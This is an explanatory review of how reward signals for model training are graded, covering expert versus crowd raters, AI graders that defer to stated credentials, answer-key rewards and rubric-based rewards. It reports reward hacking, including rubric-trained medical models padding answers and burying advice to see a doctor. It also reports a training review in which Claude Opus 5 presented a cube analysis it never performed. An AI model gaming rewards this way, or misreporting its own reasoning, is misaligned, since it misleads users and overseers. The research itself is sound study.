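*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) re-analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. Jha found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, presumably including cases where one of them called a tie. In the same dataset, Findeis and colleagues found that experts favoured long answers slightly less than non-experts did.

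Jha compared the groups only on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because pairs that produce agreement within each group are probably easier.

Even so, both groups ranked the six models in the same order, though this was partly luck. Switching groups moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and the closest two models were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change rank.

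None of these figures measures correctness, because MultiPref has no answer key. Two experts can disagree about two correct answers if one prefers brevity and the other wants more background. The matching rankings don't show that crowdworkers recognise correct answers either. Stronger models tend to write more clearly and make fewer mistakes, so people who voted only for clarity might rank the models in the same order as people who checked every fact. A better test would use pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and count how often each group chose the right one.

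The disagreements could matter more for training than for rankings. A ranking averages thousands of votes, but a reward model learns from each one, so reversing a vote changes what the model learns. Jha suspects that the choice of raters would change a reward model, but did not train one to test this.

### Why not hire experts for everything?

Experts are too slow to grade answers while a model trains. Each run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) lasted 300 steps, with 64 requests per step and eight answers to each request, which makes 153,600 answers for one small model in one subject. A specialist who spent 15 minutes on each answer would need about 19 years of full-time work. Developers can instead have experts judge a sample and train a reward model to imitate them, but that brings back the reward model's biases. Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting one of these biases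 can strengthen another.

Expertise is also narrow. A cardiologist is a non-expert overseer when rating an answer about contract law, and may be one when rating an answer about oncology. The physicians who were asked the virus question did no better than students, so a medical degree does not guarantee the statistical knowledge the question requires. A developer has to match each question to someone who knows its subject, and deciding who qualifies can take expertise too.

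Experts probably rely less on surface cues when the material is in their field. The researchers who voted in SciArena, for example, penalised citations that didn't support the claim, though their task also differed from lay voters' in several ways.

### Do AI graders defer to titles?

An AI grader is cheap enough to score every answer during training, and it may have more medical or legal knowledge than any rater the developer could afford. But it can also rely on credentials instead of checking the reasoning.

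In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question they added one line, such as "A [persona] thinks the answer is [X]". The persona had one of four ranks, and the endorsed answer was sometimes wrong. The line gave no reasons, so it could influence the model only through the persona's rank and the endorsed answer.

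The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions, calculated from the changes the researchers report. Without an endorsement, the model got 54.3% right.

| Who endorsed an answer | Accuracy when the endorsed answer was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
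| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

A physician's endorsement raised the model's accuracy by 38.1 percentage points when the endorsement was right and lowered it by 35.6 points when the endorsement was wrong. The first-year student's correct endorsement lowered accuracy by 12.7 points. Mammen and colleagues describe this effect as near zero, which doesn't match their figures. The physician's wrong endorsements also left the model more confident in its choices.

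In this experiment, people at every level endorsed right and wrong answers alike, so their rank gave no clue to which answer was correct. Outside the experiment, some deference to a physician is sensible, since physicians usually know more medicine than students. The researchers read each model's choice directly from the probabilities it gave to the options, without having it write out any reasoning first. This weakens the conclusion that reasoning models are just as susceptible, because a model that worked through the problem might have resisted more. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models have.

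More importantly, the models were answering questions, not grading other models' answers. A grader would see the credential in the text it was judging and might discount it. Nahar and colleagues found no consistent effect when they told language models who had written a comment, but their labels distinguished people from AI, not experts from beginners.

A second experiment by Mammen and colleagues suggests that models represent an expert's title and an expert's writing style in overlapping ways. They collected correct answers written in the manner of a professor and of a high-school student, with no titles attached, and measured the average difference in the models' internal activity. When they subtracted this difference while a model answered medical questions, a physician's wrong endorsements misled it less. However, the professor-style answers were also more precise, so the difference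 may partly reflect how informative the text was. For example, one explained that a gene-editing tool makes double-stranded breaks in DNA, while the student's version compared the tool to find-and-replace in a document.

### Whose taste do AI judges share?

Jha also had three open models judge a sample of the MultiPref pairs. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts. One matched the crowdworkers' verdict 53.8% of the time and the experts' 46.9%, a gap of 6.9 percentage points. The gaps for the other two were 5.2 and 3.7 points. These figures cover only pairs on which the model gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. Across all pairs the gaps were smaller, and two of them could be due to chance.

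It is not known why the AI judges share the crowd's preferences. They may have learned them from votes used in their training, but Jha could not test this because the judges' developers had not published where those votes came from. If this is the reason, replacing lay raters with an AI judge would keep some of the lay raters' preferences while hiding their source.

AI judges also respond to things that a person might ignore. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the judge. When Jha changed only the format in which one judge reported its verdicts, the judge agreed with its earlier verdicts just 47.2% of the time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which AI evaluators gave higher scores to longer reasoning steps even when the logic was the same.

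### Rewards from checkable results

Automatic tests aren't swayed by credentials or fluency. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model by comparing its final answer with a key or running its code against a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such rewards wherever a task allows them because they are nearly free, always give the same score for the same answer, and have fewer loopholes than a learned reward model.

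Grading with an answer key sets s to zero in the earlier reward formula, c × correct + s × style. On the virus question, the program checks for a figure of about 2%. An answer that opens "from a clinical epidemiology standpoint" and ends at 97.6% gets no reward, while a plain answer that ends at 2% gets full reward. Training can still make expert style more common, but only if the model's right answers already tend to have it. Developers can also choose to put style back into the reward, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they may want to reward style or length as well as correctness.

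Automatic tests often check only the last line of a response. A model that guesses among four options has a 25% chance of being rewarded, while one that answers "I don't know" gets nothing. Training therefore favors confident guessing unless the developer penalizes wrong answers.

Anthropic used AI tools to review about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Claude Opus 5's training. The clearest worrying pattern was a confident final answer that the model's own reasoning did not support, mostly in mathematics. In one puzzle about folding a cube, the reasoning amounted to a guess that the answer was usually B. But the reply, which is all a lay reader would see, presented an analysis of how the diagonals on the faces met. The model had never done that analysis. The review doesn't establish that answer keys caused this, but grading against a key would have given the invented analysis the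 same reward as a real one.

Tests can be incomplete too, like the two easy ones that Wen and colleagues used to reward programs. Some correct answers are also hard for a test to recognise, because the same mathematical object can be written in many forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong AI verifier becomes important for such answers. The verifier is also an AI grader, but it has the easier task of comparing an answer with a known one.

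### Why do many questions have no answer key?

Many questions people ask have no result that a program could check. If the person with the positive test asks whether to cancel a family visit, the right advice depends on who will be there and how much risk they accept. Even the outcome wouldn't show whether the advice was right, since good advice can end badly. A passage in a contract or a poem may support several readings. Someone may have to work on a research idea for two years to learn whether it was worth the time, and nobody learns what the rejected ideas would have produced.

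In open-ended tasks, programs can check some features of an answer, but mostly superficial ones. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used code to check length, keywords, formatting and simple structure. A model trained only on those checks would learn only surface features.

### Grading against a checklist

According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), rubrics are becoming the default method for open-ended tasks such as clinical advice. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a particular question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential facts, important reasoning, optional extras and common pitfalls, each with a weight. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually those criteria's share of the total weight.

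Rubrics make better use of experts' time, because a specialist can write the criteria once and the judge can apply them to thousands of answers. They also give the judge a narrower question than "Which answer is better?" *DR Tulu* (2025) argues that concrete criteria leave less room for the judge's biases.

Adding up rubric points can rank a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose a rubric for the virus question gives 5 points for the right figure, 3 for using the prevalence, and 1 each for ten extras, such as suggesting a second test. A plain answer that gets the figure and the prevalence right earns 8 of 18 points. A long answer that ignores the prevalence and wrongly concludes 97.6%, but includes every extra, earns 10.

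*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found this in medicine. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, then scored its answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage, like the training reward, measures the share of detailed criteria the answers met. Appropriateness measures whether they made the right decision for the user, based on separate criteria written by physicians. An AI judge applied both sets of criteria.

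| | Before training | Trained, points added up | Trained, criteria grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 26.6 | 32.1 | 35.0 |
| Appropriateness | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |

With the usual scoring, answers became four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to see a doctor. In another case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before saying to call an ambulance.

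The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while a simple rewording raised it by about 1. Removing the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. So even before training, an answer could gain reward by mentioning the things a specialist would mention, without the judgement that makes them useful. This is the closest that research on rubrics has come to showing a reward for merely sounding expert.

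Cutting the answers by 42% did not change appropriateness, which suggests that length was more a symptom than the cause. Grouping the criteria recovered part of the loss, but appropriateness stayed well below its starting level. Under this grouping, the model earned points only if it met every criterion in a group and did not trigger a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The untrained model's cautious answers scored well on appropriateness but missed most of the detailed criteria. In creative writing and dialogue, two AI judges that saw no rubric mostly preferred the trained models, so the collapse was not universal.

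*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but not more of those that required something to be absent. This is a correlation, but a simple explanation is that each extra sentence is another chance to include something the criteria require.

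One remedy is to penalize padding during training. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) added a reward for making each part of an answer both necessary and factually correct. On one set of medical questions, judges preferred the rubric-trained model to the untrained one only 10.6% of the time without this reward and 68.0% of the time with it. An AI grader still has to decide which statements are correct, so the method depends on that grader's knowledge.

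Changing the rubric during training may also help. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template earns less reward. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, aimed to stop models from exploiting a rubric that never changes. People preferred the resulting creative writing to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons, though that measures taste. Neither method guarantees an unbiased judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in AI judges to watch models learn to exploit them.

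### Which cues does each replacement remove?

Automatic tests come closest to solving the problem, but only for the part of an answer that they check. Replacing non-expert graders with experts or AI changes which cues raise an answer's grade. In the table, an asterisk marks entries inferred from related evidence or from how the method works, rather than measured directly.

| Replacement | Removes or weakens | Keeps | Adds |
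|---|---|---|---|
| Expert graders | Jargon from their own field*, citations that don't support the claim* | Length and formatting, slightly weakened; jargon from other fields* | The writing conventions of their own field* |
| AI graders | Reliance on an answer's opening when time is short* | Length, stated titles* | The order in which the answers appear |
| Answer keys and tests | Every cue outside the part that the program reads | Confident claims and invented reasoning, which cost nothing* | The expected answer format*; in open-ended tasks, length, keywords and layout |
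| Rubrics with an AI judge | A general impression of polish* | Length, the judge's own biases | Naming things that are likely to be on the list |
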